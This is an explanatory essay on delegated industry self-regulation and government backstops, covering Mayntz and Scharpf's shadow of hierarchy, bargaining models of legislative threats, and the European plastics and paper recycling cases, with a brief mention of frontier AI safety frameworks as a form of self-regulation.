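# Government backstops and the effectiveness of delegated industry self-regulation

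## Self-regulation and the powers a government keeps

Self-regulation means that an industry writes, monitors or enforces the rules for its own conduct. It is common in advertising, insurance, sport, the press and the professions. A self-regulatory organization usually does the work. This is a private association that the industry runs or pays for, and it makes and enforces rules for its members. Some industries set up such a scheme unprompted. Self-regulation is delegated when a government assigns the job to the industry, or recognises or knowingly tolerates an existing scheme, while keeping powers of its own over the scheme. Together, those powers are the government's backstop.

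How much a backstop matters depends on more than the government's formal powers. A ministry that can reject an industry's code may never read one, while a ministry with no formal power may still get a strict code because firms expect a law if they do nothing. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the way private parties negotiate and act differently when they know the state could impose a decision.

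### Why governments delegate

Economists usually analyse delegation with principal-agent theory, which covers any case where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). Here the principal is normally the legislature and the agent is the industry's self-regulatory organization. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the law-and-economics literature, describes the savings that might persuade a legislature to delegate. Firms already know their own practices and which innovations are feasible, so the information needed for a rule costs less to gather. Monitoring is cheaper for the same reason, and because people within a trade tend to trust one another. Less formal procedures make a bad rule quicker to amend. The industry also pays the administrative costs, which taxpayers would otherwise bear.

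Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, add that a government may want a policy to survive changes of government, and that moving it out of day-to-day politics makes it more stable. In their European cases, though, the reasons for delegating were mostly expertise and speed. Officials could not have handled the technical problems of recycling plastic and paper without the industries' knowledge, and the EU handed detailed securities rules to expert committees because the older procedure was slow. Ogus also reports that governments can be drawn to self-regulation because its costs appear in no public accounts, which lets them take credit for protecting consumers while somebody else pays.

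Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, put the benefits and the main cost into one model. A legislature passes an outline law with an intended effect $L^*$. Nobody can foresee exactly how the law will work out, so its actual effect is $L^* + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error with mean zero. Once the error is visible, supplementary rules can shift the effect by $\Delta L$, to a final value $L$. The shift costs the economy $\gamma(\Delta L)^2$, and Grajzl and Murrell assume that $\gamma$ is smaller when the industry holds the rule-making power than when the government does. Leaving adjustment costs aside, producers would like $L$ to equal $p$ and consumers would like it to equal $c$. The producers' payoff is

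$$pL - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[L^2 + \gamma(\Delta L)^2\right].$$

A producer body that could choose $\Delta L$ alone would maximise this by setting it at $(p - L^* - \varepsilon)/(1+\gamma)$. The body undoes a share $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the error, so lower adjustment costs give better-fitting rules. With made-up values of $\gamma = 1$ for the industry and $\gamma = 3$ for the government, an industry body would correct half of the error and a ministry a quarter. Delegation therefore looks better the harder it is to predict how a law will work. But the industry also pulls the rules toward $p$, whatever consumers want. In the full model the government and the producers bargain over $\Delta L$, and holding the rule-making power strengthens the producers' position. Grajzl and Murrell assume the industry's cost advantage and set aside whether firms obey their own organization.

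### The principal-agent problem

In these arrangements, the industry body (the agent) knows more than the government (the principal) and gains from doing less than it promised. Héritier and Lehmkuhl name two resulting risks. The first is adverse selection, where the government cannot tell in advance whether the body it picks is able or willing to do the job. The second is moral hazard, where the body can slacken once it has the job because the government sees too little of what it does. Expertise, the main reason to delegate, makes both risks worse. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize that the more technically complex a field is, the less control the government will have.

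As remedies, governments can inspect constantly, make it easy for outsiders to report problems, control the agent's budget, prescribe its procedures or threaten a new law. Most of these require money or expertise, so a government that uses them loses part of what it saved by delegating.

An industry can abuse its position by doing too little, but also by writing overly strict rules that keep competitors out. Professional associations have set entry requirements higher than clients needed and banned advertising in the name of ethics, which made prices harder to compare. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's verdict that under self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset", meaning that the regulator serves the firms it oversees. The evidence is more mixed. Researchers found strong signs of excess earnings among eyeglass suppliers, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists, but less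 conclusive ones among architects and other medical professions. A general study by the economist Alex Maurizi found a significant link between licensing and earnings in about half the schemes it covered.

The same problem recurs inside the industry, where each member would like the good reputation that common standards bring but could save money by quietly falling below them. Knill and Lehmkuhl (2002), in *Private Actors and the State*, call this a defection problem and give pollution and consumer protection as examples. Technical standards are easier because all producers want their products to work together, and although they may disagree over whose design to adopt, they can settle that by bargaining. An industry's success at writing compatibility standards is therefore weak evidence that it can restrain itself when restraint costs money.

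### Degrees of distance from the state

In pure self-regulation, private actors make the rules without political intervention. Around 2011, for example, Australian record companies labelled their recordings under an industry code that was not backed by legislation, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms*.

In self-regulation within a legal framework, private actors draft the rules under terms set by statute. Australian broadcasting groups developed their content codes under the Broadcasting Services Act 1992, and the public media authority monitored the codes and dealt with unresolved complaints.

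In joint rule-making, officials and private actors work out the rules together. The Florence Energy Forum, where public agencies and private actors helped make policy for European energy markets, comes close to this.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl call joint rule-making "co-regulation", but the Australian Law Reform Commission applies the same word to the broadcasting codes. Pure self-regulation is also hard to define. Australian advertisers ran their own complaints system with no statute behind it, yet the Commission thought it arguable that the system involved government influence, because governments might have regulated advertising had it not existed. Knill and Lehmkuhl ask whether the state could step in directly if the industry failed, which is a more practical test than whether a statute exists. Where the state could not, they call the arrangement private self-regulation, even if the state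 encourages it.

In artificial intelligence, a voluntary practice has recently become a legal requirement for some developers. A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The first frameworks were voluntary, and *Beyond Training* (2026) classes such policies as a form of self-regulation enforced through reputation, contract and pressure between companies. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and codes of practice, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the industry's role in shaping both as substantial.

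### The three reserved rights

A backstop can contain any of three rights, in a division that follows the German sociologist Renate Mayntz:

- The ratification right is the power to approve industry-written rules, or refuse them, before they take legal effect.
- The substitution right is the power to issue rules in the industry's place when it fails to agree or its rules are inadequate. Deadlocked talks over a technical standard are a typical occasion.
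- The intervention right is the power to legislate, inspect, penalise or order action when self-regulation falls short. The Australian media authority's monitoring of broadcasters belongs here.

These rights can have very different legal bases, as the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) illustrates. The Council of the European Union's *Better law-making agreement* describes a proposed replacement, so the 2003 text is useful here for its distinctions, not as current law. Under the 2003 agreement, a legislative act could entrust its objectives to companies, unions or other recognised parties, who would then draft a voluntary agreement. The Commission checked the draft against EU law. If the act provided for it, Parliament and Council also had a ratification right as soon as a draft arrived, with two months each to suggest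 amendments or object to the agreement's entry into force.

The institutions promised much less for schemes that an industry had set up by itself. If firms broke their own code, the Commission would "consider the possibility" of proposing a law, which the legislature would then have had to pass. The prospect of new legislation is weaker than a standing legal power, which officials can use under existing law, because new legislation needs time and a majority. The US government had a standing power over ICANN, the private body that administers internet domain names. As Knill and Lehmkuhl described it in 2002, ICANN's authority rested on contracts that the Commerce Department had to renew every year.

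According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, whether firms facing only the prospect of legislation comply depends on how likely they think legislators are to carry out the threat and what form they expect it to take. A threat is credible when the industry believes that the state will act if the industry does not. Ogus doubts that self-regulatory organizations always believe this, given the cost of intervention.

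A ceremonial right is a reserved power that exists in law but does not change what the industry does. The European social dialogue, in which employers' associations and trade unions negotiate labour agreements, is a likely example. The Commission and the Council could keep an agreement from becoming legally binding by declining to endorse it. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, drawing on work by Stijn Smismans, report that this power had little practical relevance because using it would have damaged the credibility of a dialogue that the institutions wanted to succeed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes a similar problem among companies, "symbolic compliance", in which they adopt the review processes and documents that a regulator expects but their underlying practices stay much the same.

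A government's right to veto an industry's rules can influence them even if the government never uses it. If the industry drafts its rules with an eye to what the ministry will accept, the veto shapes every rule, though the ministry may never need to refuse one. Counting refusals therefore cannot show whether the veto has an effect. That requires knowing what the industry would have done without it, which is much harder to find out.

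### Four meanings of "effective"

Writers who call a self-regulatory scheme effective may be answering any of four questions:

1. Do rules appear at all?
2. How strict are they?
3. Do firms follow them?
4. Does the harm that prompted them fall?

The threat of legislation can lead an industry to regulate itself without ensuring that the scheme works. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary agreements in the European plastics and paper industries, meaning public commitments to meet a target that no law requires. The threat of legislation made both industries willing to regulate themselves, but once they had headed off the legislation, government control over implementation was weak in both. The plastics scheme performed poorly, while the paper scheme did well because market incentives favoured paper recycling. A researcher who checked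 only whether agreements appeared would have counted the threat as a success in both industries. Looking only at the paper industry's results, the researcher might have credited the government with what the market did.

Strictness is also hard to interpret, since a demanding entry standard may protect the public or only the people already in the trade. And studies often don't measure harm. Héritier and Lehmkuhl define "policy performance" as decisions plus the first measures to carry them out, such as money spent or staff hired, and explicitly exclude long-term changes in behaviour. That is reasonable for political scientists studying how policy gets made, but a policy can score high on this measure without reducing harm.

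Case selection adds a further bias. The OECD's *Industry Self Regulation* draws on 23 case studies from sectors such as advertising, toys and financial services. Most had no independent evaluation, and the set leaves out areas where self-regulation had not worked. The cases can help explain how successful schemes operate, but they cannot be used to estimate how often schemes succeed.

Ogus cites studies suggesting that workplace safety standards that employers and employees set locally worked when they were tied to national standards and people knew that someone would enforce them. Other studies Ogus cites found that protection against the risks created by small and non-unionised firms had declined.

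## Mayntz and Scharpf on why state authority helps self-regulation

The idea that a government can strengthen self-regulation by keeping powers over it came out of German research on the broader question of how far governments can steer society. In the early 1970s Renate Mayntz and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf studied what the West German government would need in order to plan and carry out ambitious reforms. Over the next two decades they and their colleagues gave up many of the assumptions about the state behind this work.

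### From planning to self-regulation

In a 1998 lecture reprinted in *Über Governance*, Mayntz (2009) traces how research on government steering changed. Planning theorists of the late 1960s told governments how to steer. In the 1970s researchers began to study how ministries developed policies, and towards the end of the decade they studied how those policies worked in practice. They found that policies often failed. Planners had made mistakes and agencies had carried out policies badly, but both had also neglected the people and organisations being targeted, who could resist a policy or quietly subvert it.

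How well they could resist depended on the field. A programme for young people or single parents deals with scattered individuals, while in other fields a government faces a few big organisations. Mayntz (1993), in *Modernization and the Logic of Interorganizational Networks*, describes these corporations, unions and medical associations as powerful in their own right. They also hold information a ministry wants and can make its decisions more acceptable to the people affected. But a government can only negotiate with organisations that are free to make their own decisions and compromise. East Germany's ruling party had made the existing organisations dependent on it and prevented independent ones from forming, so there was hardly anyone to negotiate with.

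By the mid-1980s many political scientists saw the spread of such negotiations as a sign that the state was losing control. Mayntz concludes from later research that control had mostly changed its form. She points out that the state often helped to set up the self-governing bodies, gives them their legal footing, and keeps the rights to ratify, substitute and intervene (page 18 of the collection). She illustrates the right to intervene with German health care. She writes that self-regulation under these conditions "can be more effective than either of the 'pure' governance forms", meaning state command alone or self-regulation alone.

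Mayntz does not test this claim in the lecture, but cites a 1995 volume that she and Scharpf edited, *Gesellschaftliche Selbstregelung und politische Steuerung*. Its studies cover research, health care and telecommunications. These sectors were highly organised and the state already had strong influence in them, so they are a favourable setting for the argument. An industry with no strong association, or with little previous involvement with the state, might behave differently. Even in the organised sectors, Mayntz and Scharpf expected self-regulation to handle regulatory problems in many respects but not in all.

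### What a possible state decision does to a negotiation

Scharpf supplied much of the reasoning for why the combination might work. In *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts* (1991), he compares command and negotiation using the economist Nicholas Kaldor's criterion, under which a measure passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full. An ideal government could meet this standard by ordering every such measure. But it would need a lot of information, authority over all the causes of a problem, and leaders who pursue the common good.

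According to a theorem that Scharpf takes from the economist Ronald Coase, even self-interested negotiators will agree on every measure that passes Kaldor's test, because the winners can pay the losers to accept it. This holds only if bargaining costs nothing and nobody minds how the gains are divided. In politics, such payments are often impractical or forbidden, so the parties have to do a lot of bargaining to put together packages in which each side wins something.

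The main difficulty, according to Scharpf, is what he calls the negotiation dilemma. The parties should share information and trust one another to find the best solution, but each has a better chance of getting a good share of the gains by bluffing, threatening and holding out. Anyone whose consent is required can block the whole deal. Talks drag on and then collapse or end in a poor compromise.

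When the state could decide the matter alone but would rather have an agreement, either for political reasons or because officials know too little to write a good rule, Scharpf argues that stubbornness no longer helps. A party that blocks the deal can't count on keeping things as they are, so constructive proposals have more influence and agreement takes less effort. He adds that the possible state decision matters even if everyone involved would consider it a bad one.

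In a hypothetical example, a reform of an industry's rules is worth +6 to group A and −2 to group B, while the status quo is worth 0 to both. The reform passes Kaldor's test because A could compensate B and still have 4 left. But if both groups must consent and A cannot pay B, B refuses and the status quo remains.

Add a ministry that may act if the talks fail. With probability $p$ it imposes a cruder rule, worth +4 to A and −5 to B, and otherwise the status quo stays. Refusing the reform is now worth $-5p$ to B on average, so B accepts when

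$$-2 \ge -5p, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge 0.4.$$

A expects $4p$ from failed talks, which is never more than 4, and so always prefers the reform.

The ministry's rule is bad policy because both groups like it less than the reform, and together they lose 1 compared with doing nothing. It still works as a threat, so a government's authority can help even if it writes rules badly. But once the talks have failed, a ministry that cares about the groups' total payoff would do better not to impose the rule. If B guesses this, B's estimate of $p$ falls and the threat weakens.

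If the imposed rule would instead give A +9, with B's loss still at −5, failed talks would be worth $9p$ to A. A would then hold out if $9p$ exceeded 6, that is, if $p$ were above two thirds.

| Probability that the ministry acts | B's expected result from refusing | A's, if the imposed rule gives A +4 | A's, if it gives A +9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
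| 0.6 | −3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | −4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | −5 | 4 | 9 |

With +4 for A, the groups agree at any probability of 0.4 or higher. With +9, they agree only between 0.4 and two thirds, because above that A would rather wait for the ministry. So making intervention more likely can prevent agreement if it leads one side to expect a better result from waiting for the ministry than from the deal.

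If A can pay B, the threat also lowers the price. Without a ministry, A has to offer at least 2. At $p = 0.2$, refusing is worth −1 to B, so an offer of 1 is enough. Scharpf makes a related argument about redistribution, that voluntary talks mostly reproduce the parties' starting positions, which include every threat and legal right each side can use. Negotiators will therefore rarely take much from a privileged group, while a parliamentary majority can do so against the group's will. By threatening to legislate, the government shifts the starting positions without having to pass the law.

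Scharpf offers one piece of evidence, in a footnote. The governments of the European Community replaced the unanimity requirement in the Council of Ministers with a rule that let a qualified majority outvote the rest. The ministers still voted unanimously, but they negotiated faster. The theory predicts this result, but the case is only an analogy, because the ministers could be outvoted by their equals rather than overruled by a state. Other things may also have changed at the same time.

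Parties also cooperate for reasons unrelated to state authority. *Games Real Actors Could Play* (Scharpf, 1994) places negotiations inside either hierarchical organisations or self-organising networks. Partners who expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to cooperate, because each can later punish the other for letting them down. An industry that reaches agreement while a ministry is watching might therefore have agreed without the ministry.

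### Costs to outsiders and broken promises

Everyone affected by the reform in the illustration took part in the negotiation, but an industry's rules usually affect people who have no part in negotiating them. A deal might give A +6, B +1 and consumers −10. A and B would sign it at once, and a ministry that steps in only after a deadlock would not intervene, although the deal leaves society worse off by 3. Mayntz acknowledges the danger that negotiators will solve their own problem by shifting the burden to outsiders.

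Scharpf thinks that parties often drop options that would harm the established interests of third parties, even when nobody forces them to. He calls this negative coordination. He and Mayntz first noticed it among German ministries, which limited their proposals to what other ministries could accept. But this restraint protects third parties only if they have a protected legal position or some way to retaliate, and consumers who don't know that a rule exists have neither.

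State authority also has to solve problems other than deadlock. In *Governance with/out Government*, Börzel (2010) argues that negotiators are less likely to exploit outsiders if the government reviews their agreement, and that this review matters most when companies or professional associations negotiate. She also expects the possibility of intervention to keep firms to their promises, since business associations can rarely punish their own members hard enough. A government that holds only one of the three rights leaves the other problems open, because the substitution right mainly helps against deadlock, the ratification right against deals at outsiders' expense, and the intervention right against broken promises.

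Some industries have little reason to negotiate. Scharpf observes that private parties negotiate partly because they need laws or other resources that only the state can provide. Those who can legally and practically reach their goals alone will negotiate only if the state offers them a strong positive incentive.

### The dilemma of weak states

Börzel points out that the more easily a government can impose rules, the more reason companies have to cooperate with it. But the government then also has less reason to cooperate with them, because sharing decisions reduces its autonomy and it could solve the problem alone. She concludes that negotiated governance needs a "medium shadow of hierarchy", meaning a state strong enough to be taken seriously but too weak to do everything itself. She gives no way to measure "medium", so it is hard to say in advance whether a particular state qualifies.

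*Governance without a state* (Börzel and Risse, 2010) discusses the dilemma that arises in the worst case, when a state cannot enforce its rules. Where public institutions are weak, people depend most on private bodies to make rules and provide services, but the government is least able to get those bodies to do so. In the illustration, $p$ would be close to zero. A weak government also has reason to fear that richer companies will capture it. If they do the job badly, the government cannot take it back, because it delegated the job only when it could not do it itself.

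Börzel and Risse nevertheless maintain that private governance can work without a strong state, because other pressures can take the state's place. Börzel's 2010 paper describes four:

- **Fear of having nothing.** Companies may provide something themselves if they need it and the state will not supply it. Multinational firms in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS.
- **Foreign states and international organisations.** A company's home country may bind it to standards abroad, and in places such as Bosnia and Afghanistan outside powers exercised authority directly.
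- **Markets.** Campaigners can damage a well-known brand if its customers care how it behaves.
- **Local communities and peers.** South African mining companies put pressure on each other because one firm's scandal could lower share prices across the sector.

These pressures can get companies to act, but they do the rest of the state's job less well. A firm that acts for fear of having nothing has no reason to help people it does not need. Börzel describes the firms' HIV programmes as a "club good", a benefit limited to a group, here employees and their families, which pressure from society might then extend to others. Consumers and campaigners can make breaking a promise more damaging, though mostly for companies with a brand to protect. None of the four pressures gives outsiders an authority that checks a rule on their behalf before it takes effect, as a ratification right does, unless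 a foreign government or international body takes on that role.

Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, is more sceptical that the substitutes are independent of the state. Foreign pressure comes from working states or from organisations made up of them. Brand pressure works best on firms that sell to consumers in such states, and markets need some regulation. Local communities are most effective when foreign governments or international organisations take up their demands. In Nigeria's Niger Delta, communities joined with international campaigners against Shell. The company then embraced the norms of corporate social responsibility, but its compliance in the delta remained disputed. The substitutes therefore often still depend on state authority from outside the country. Fear of having nothing is the exception, since it comes from the state's absence, but even there Börzel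 thinks outside authority may be needed to make companies keep their commitments.

She also finds that the substitutes work better for some tasks than for others. Companies increasingly accept that they should limit the harm they cause, for example by polluting less. Providing a public service, such as a clinic for people with HIV, usually costs far more, and most companies would at best help a government do it. Krasner and Risse (2014), in *External Actors State Building and Service Provision*, likewise argue that the success of outside actors in weak states depends on the complexity of the task, the actors' legitimacy, and whether the effort has proper institutions and resources.

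Later work emphasizes trust rather than threats. In *Governance Under Anarchy*, Börzel and Risse (2021) attribute good governance in weak states to fair, transparent institutions that suit their purpose, to governors whom people accept as legitimate, and to trust among citizens. If they are right, a state's power to impose decisions matters less than Mayntz and Scharpf's argument implies. Börzel (2010) reports an objection from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who holds that people trust each other to obey rules because a government enforces them. On her view, trust could hardly replace state authority.

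### Accountability, motives and borders

Mayntz herself names several limits of the theory. Private organisations that help make public rules usually have no democratic mandate, and she does not accept negotiation among them as a substitute for democracy. Praising cooperation between organised interests could even help revive old corporatist ideas, in which such interests take over part of the work of government. Scharpf had already called accountability an unsolved problem in 1991. He wrote that voters and critics hold politicians responsible for far more than they control, and that no theory of democratic responsibility fitted a state that governs by negotiation. When the state keeps a right to intervene, voters can see who could have acted, but this does not show them who wrote the rule or why the ministry accepted it.

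In a 2001 essay, Mayntz criticises her own tradition for assuming that politicians mainly want to solve society's problems. The illustration has the same weakness if one reads the ministry as a neutral referee. Group A might lobby the ministry until the rule the ministry would impose is worth +9 to A, and then refuse a reasonable deal. The state's authority would then encourage the stubbornness that Scharpf expected it to reduce. In her introduction to the collection, Mayntz treats whether self-regulation and cooperation with the state serve the common interest as an empirical question.

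The sociologist Niklas Luhmann raised a more fundamental objection, comparing governments' attempts to steer the economy to the rain dance of the Hopi. He described modern society as a set of systems that each communicate in terms of their own distinction: paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, and having power or not having it in politics. In his view, instructions from one system cannot keep their intended meaning in another, so one system can only "irritate" another, with results that nobody controls.

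Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), in *Politische Steuerung*, reply that the economy responds strongly, and often predictably, to changes in law and money. Studies had found that financial incentives influenced companies much more when governments also campaigned to persuade them. Where a sector resisted reform, Mayntz had traced the resistance to organised groups with political influence, and she saw no need for a theory of closed systems to explain it. Some of the government programmes she and Scharpf studied succeeded and others failed, so they looked for the conditions that made the difference. They admit that someone with Luhmann's interests could have treated the successes as chance variation, so their cases do not refute him.

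The disagreement may matter less for a backstop than it first appears. B accepts the reform because the ministry's rule would cost 5, and even on Luhmann's account the economy can register a cost. His objection is a bigger problem for the ministry, because officials who cannot predict how an industry will react will struggle to choose a threat that leads to the rule they want.

By 2005 Mayntz and Scharpf agreed with Luhmann that governments had lost some control over the economy, but they blamed political choices. Western governments had removed capital controls and trade barriers, which let companies choose where to produce without losing access to their home market. National governments could then do little to cross-border business except relieve and promote it, and governing at a higher level had not made up for the loss. Mayntz noted in a 1998 lecture that self-regulating bodies were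 still mostly national in scope while decisions moved to Europe. She also noted that there was no identifiable steering authority at the global level, and so nobody to hold the three rights.

Mobility also weakens a threat that a government is fully prepared to carry out. Suppose B can escape the imposed rule by moving production abroad at a cost of 1. Refusing the reform then costs B at most 1, while accepting it costs 2, so B refuses even if the ministry is certain to act. The threat works again if the rule applies to everything sold in the country, wherever it was made, and B cannot do without its customers there.

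## The threat of new legislation

A government with no legal power over an industry's conduct can still threaten to ask the legislature for it. This is the loosest form of the intervention right and the easiest to use, since a minister only has to announce that a law will follow unless firms act on their own. Inaraja Vera (2025) reports in *Voluntary Regulation* that American legislatures and agencies increasingly rely on persuasion instead of mandates. Glachant (2004) points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that many "voluntary" agreements on pollution exist because firms feared a law.

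In Scharpf's account, the possibility of a state decision helps private parties agree with one another. Economists have mostly studied a simpler negotiation, in which one firm and one regulator bargain over how much the firm will promise in order to keep a law from passing.

### How much a firm will promise

An influential model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. A regulator and a polluting firm discuss a voluntary cut in pollution of size $a$. If they fail to agree, the legislature passes a law with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The firm accepts a target if meeting it costs no more than the law would cost on average:

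$$C_V(a) \le p\,C_M.$$

Here $C_V(a)$ is the cost of making the cut however the firm likes, and $C_M$ is the cost of obeying the law. A law often prescribes the method as well as the result, so the same cut usually costs more under one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voluntary cut of size $a$ costs a firm $a^2$. A law would require a cut of 10 and cost the firm 125, compared with 100 if it made the same cut by its own methods. If the firm thinks the law will pass with probability $p$, it will accept any voluntary target that is no more expensive than the law is on average, so $a^2 \le 125p$. At a probability of 40%, it will accept a target of up to $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. If the regulator sought legislation instead, the average cut would be 4, because there would be a 40% chance of a cut of 10 and otherwise no cut.

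Most of that gap arises because each further unit of pollution costs more to remove, so a certain, moderate cut costs the firm much less than a gamble between no cut and a large one. Even if the law were not clumsy and cost only 100, the firm would still accept about 6.3.

The firm's limit is the upper end of the range of possible deals, and the lower end is the smallest cut the regulator would accept. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides based on a textbook by the economist Charles Kolstad, derives this minimum in a similar game. Suppose each unit of the cut is worth 20 to society and the regulator counts the firm's costs as costs to society. A voluntary cut is then worth $20a - a^2$, which is highest at $a = 10$. The law is worth $200 - 125 = 75$, or 30 on average when $p = 0.4$. The regulator would therefore accept any deal with $20a - a^2 \ge 30$, which requires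 a cut of at least about 1.6.

| Probability of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Average cut from legislating | Most the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10 | 11.2 |

Bargaining power determines where in this range the deal falls. A regulator who can make a single, final offer gets 7.1 at $p = 0.4$. If the firm can make the final offer, the result is 1.6, less than half of what legislating would achieve on average. Both sides still prefer that deal to the gamble, because it saves the firm a lot of money. People who live next to the plant and own no shares in it would be better off with the gamble. Segerson (1998) warns in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* that agreements negotiated one-on-one can lead to low levels of protection.

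Segerson and Miceli find that with a single firm, there is always a deal that benefits both sides, and that the firm generally makes a larger voluntary cut when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed. In the illustration, this becomes possible at $p = 0.8$, where the firm would accept a cut of 10.

The table also helps explain why governments favor voluntary agreements most when the agreements can achieve little. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), governments can use such agreements when other instruments face strong political opposition, which means a low $p$. At $p = 0.1$ the best available deal is three and a half times as good as the average result of trying to legislate, while at $p = 0.8$ it is only a quarter better. But the deal at 0.1 achieves only about a third of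 what the law would require. A minister can truthfully defend it as much better than the alternative, even though most of the pollution will continue.

When legislation threatens several firms, each would prefer that the others do what is needed to prevent it. Suppose ten similar firms promise a joint cut and the government monitors only the total. A firm that does nothing avoids the full cost of its share but reduces the total cut by a tenth, which may not be enough to make the government revive the bill. Segerson and Miceli conclude that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

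Some statistical evidence suggests that firms respond to the threat of legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, and found that firms across many industries reduced their releases of toxic chemicals as membership grew. The measure is indirect, though. Members of conservation groups also choose what to buy, complain to plant managers and talk to newspapers, so firms may have been responding to them rather than to the prospect of a law.

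### After the signature

Suppose the firm in the illustration promised a cut of 7.1 because it thought the law had a 40% chance of passing. Then an election changes the government's priorities, or the officials drafting the bill move to other work, and the chance falls to 10%. The law's expected cost drops from 50 to 12.5. The largest cut still worth making is now about 3.5, half of what the firm promised. This assumes that the government would reward a partial cut by leaving the chance at 10%. If it would react the same way to any breach, the firm's cheapest course is to do nothing.

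A binding contract would prevent this, but almost no voluntary agreements with polluters are legally binding. Glachant therefore models a firm whose only punishment for breaking its promise is the law it was trying to avoid. The regulator requests the law after the breach, so the punishment comes later and the firm gives it less weight. The firm keeps its promise only if

$$C(a) \le \delta\,[C(L) + x].$$

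$C(L)$ is the cost of the cut $L$ that the law would require, $x$ is what the firm would spend on lobbying to soften the law, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to future costs. Suppose $\delta = 0.5$, the firm does not lobby, and the law is certain to follow a breach. A law that costs 125 then counts as only 62.5 to the firm, and the firm in the illustration will keep a promise of up to about 7.9. If the regulator asks for 10, the firm will still sign and then break its promise, because the delay alone is worth 62.5 to it.

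In Glachant's model, a firm is willing to sign any agreement, however strict, so the regulator can't infer from the signature whether the firm intends to comply. A regulator who doesn't know how patient the firm is may have to ask for less strict terms to make compliance likely.

Lobbying weakens the law the legislature would pass, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But that law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so weakening it gives the firm less reason to comply. With perfect enforcement, the first effect would be stronger, and the firm would even agree to cut pollution somewhat more than the law would require, because an agreement saves it the cost of lobbying. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) concludes that agreements without enforcement can still serve society better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither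 the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily.

Voluntary action can make a law less likely. Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of legislation, $p$, as fixed, but Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator raise it by lobbying the legislature, which takes time and money. The more a firm has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator lobbies less.

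The effect can be large. In the illustration, the law is worth 75 to society if the firm has done nothing. If the firm has already made a voluntary cut of 3, society already has 51 of that benefit, and the law would add only 24. If the chance of a law is proportional to what it would add, that chance falls from 40% to about 13%, and the largest total cut the firm will accept in negotiations falls from 7.1 to about 4.9. Once the firm has made a cut of 5, the law would add nothing, and a regulator who weighs costs against benefits would stop asking for it.

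Fleckinger and Glachant find that early action of this kind makes society worse off when the regulator then negotiates an agreement, because the firm acts early to weaken the regulator's bargaining position. If the regulator can only legislate, early action makes society better off. But when the chance of a law is fixed and the regulator can influence only its strictness, early action does not affect welfare.

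None of these models assumes that firms are dishonest or officials are lazy. A threat of legislation is strongest when nobody has acted on the problem, so a deal weakens it.

### Plastics and paper

Héritier and Eckert's study of the European plastics and paper industries is one of the few that followed such threats after an agreement was signed. They compared six cases of self-regulation, conducted 46 interviews and tested six hypotheses about when industries regulate themselves and how well it works. Two of the hypotheses concern the government's power. The first is that industries start to regulate themselves when a government takes first steps toward passing or tightening a law. The second is that self-regulation works better when the government has more rigorous instruments of control.

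The evidence fits the first hypothesis well, but the government had only weak control over both industries after they signed the agreements. It had used the threat of legislation to get the agreements and had little left to enforce them with.

The makers of PVC, a plastic used in pipes and window frames, had promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes a year by 2010. They had reached 38,800 tonnes by 2005 and 83,000 by the end of 2006, about two fifths of the target with four years to go. The paper industry, for which used paper is a valuable raw material, met its 56% recycling target.

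A condition from Segerson's work on food safety helps explain the difference. Without a threat of legislation or a subsidy, a firm will take a protective measure if the extra revenue and goodwill, plus the damages it expects to avoid, exceed the cost. The market benefit was large enough for paper but not for PVC, so the PVC scheme depended more on outside pressure, which had faded.

Héritier and Eckert wrote before the PVC deadline, however. The industry's recycling programme later reported about 260,000 tonnes for 2010, well above the target of 200,000. Their negative verdict on the plastics scheme therefore looks premature, at least on tonnage. The result also fits poorly with the theory that a promise loses its force when the threat of legislation fades, since recycling grew fastest years after the threat had receded. The approaching deadline may have revived the industry's fear of a law.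 Companies may also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of missing a target they had announced in public. The tonnage doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the target was demanding to begin with.

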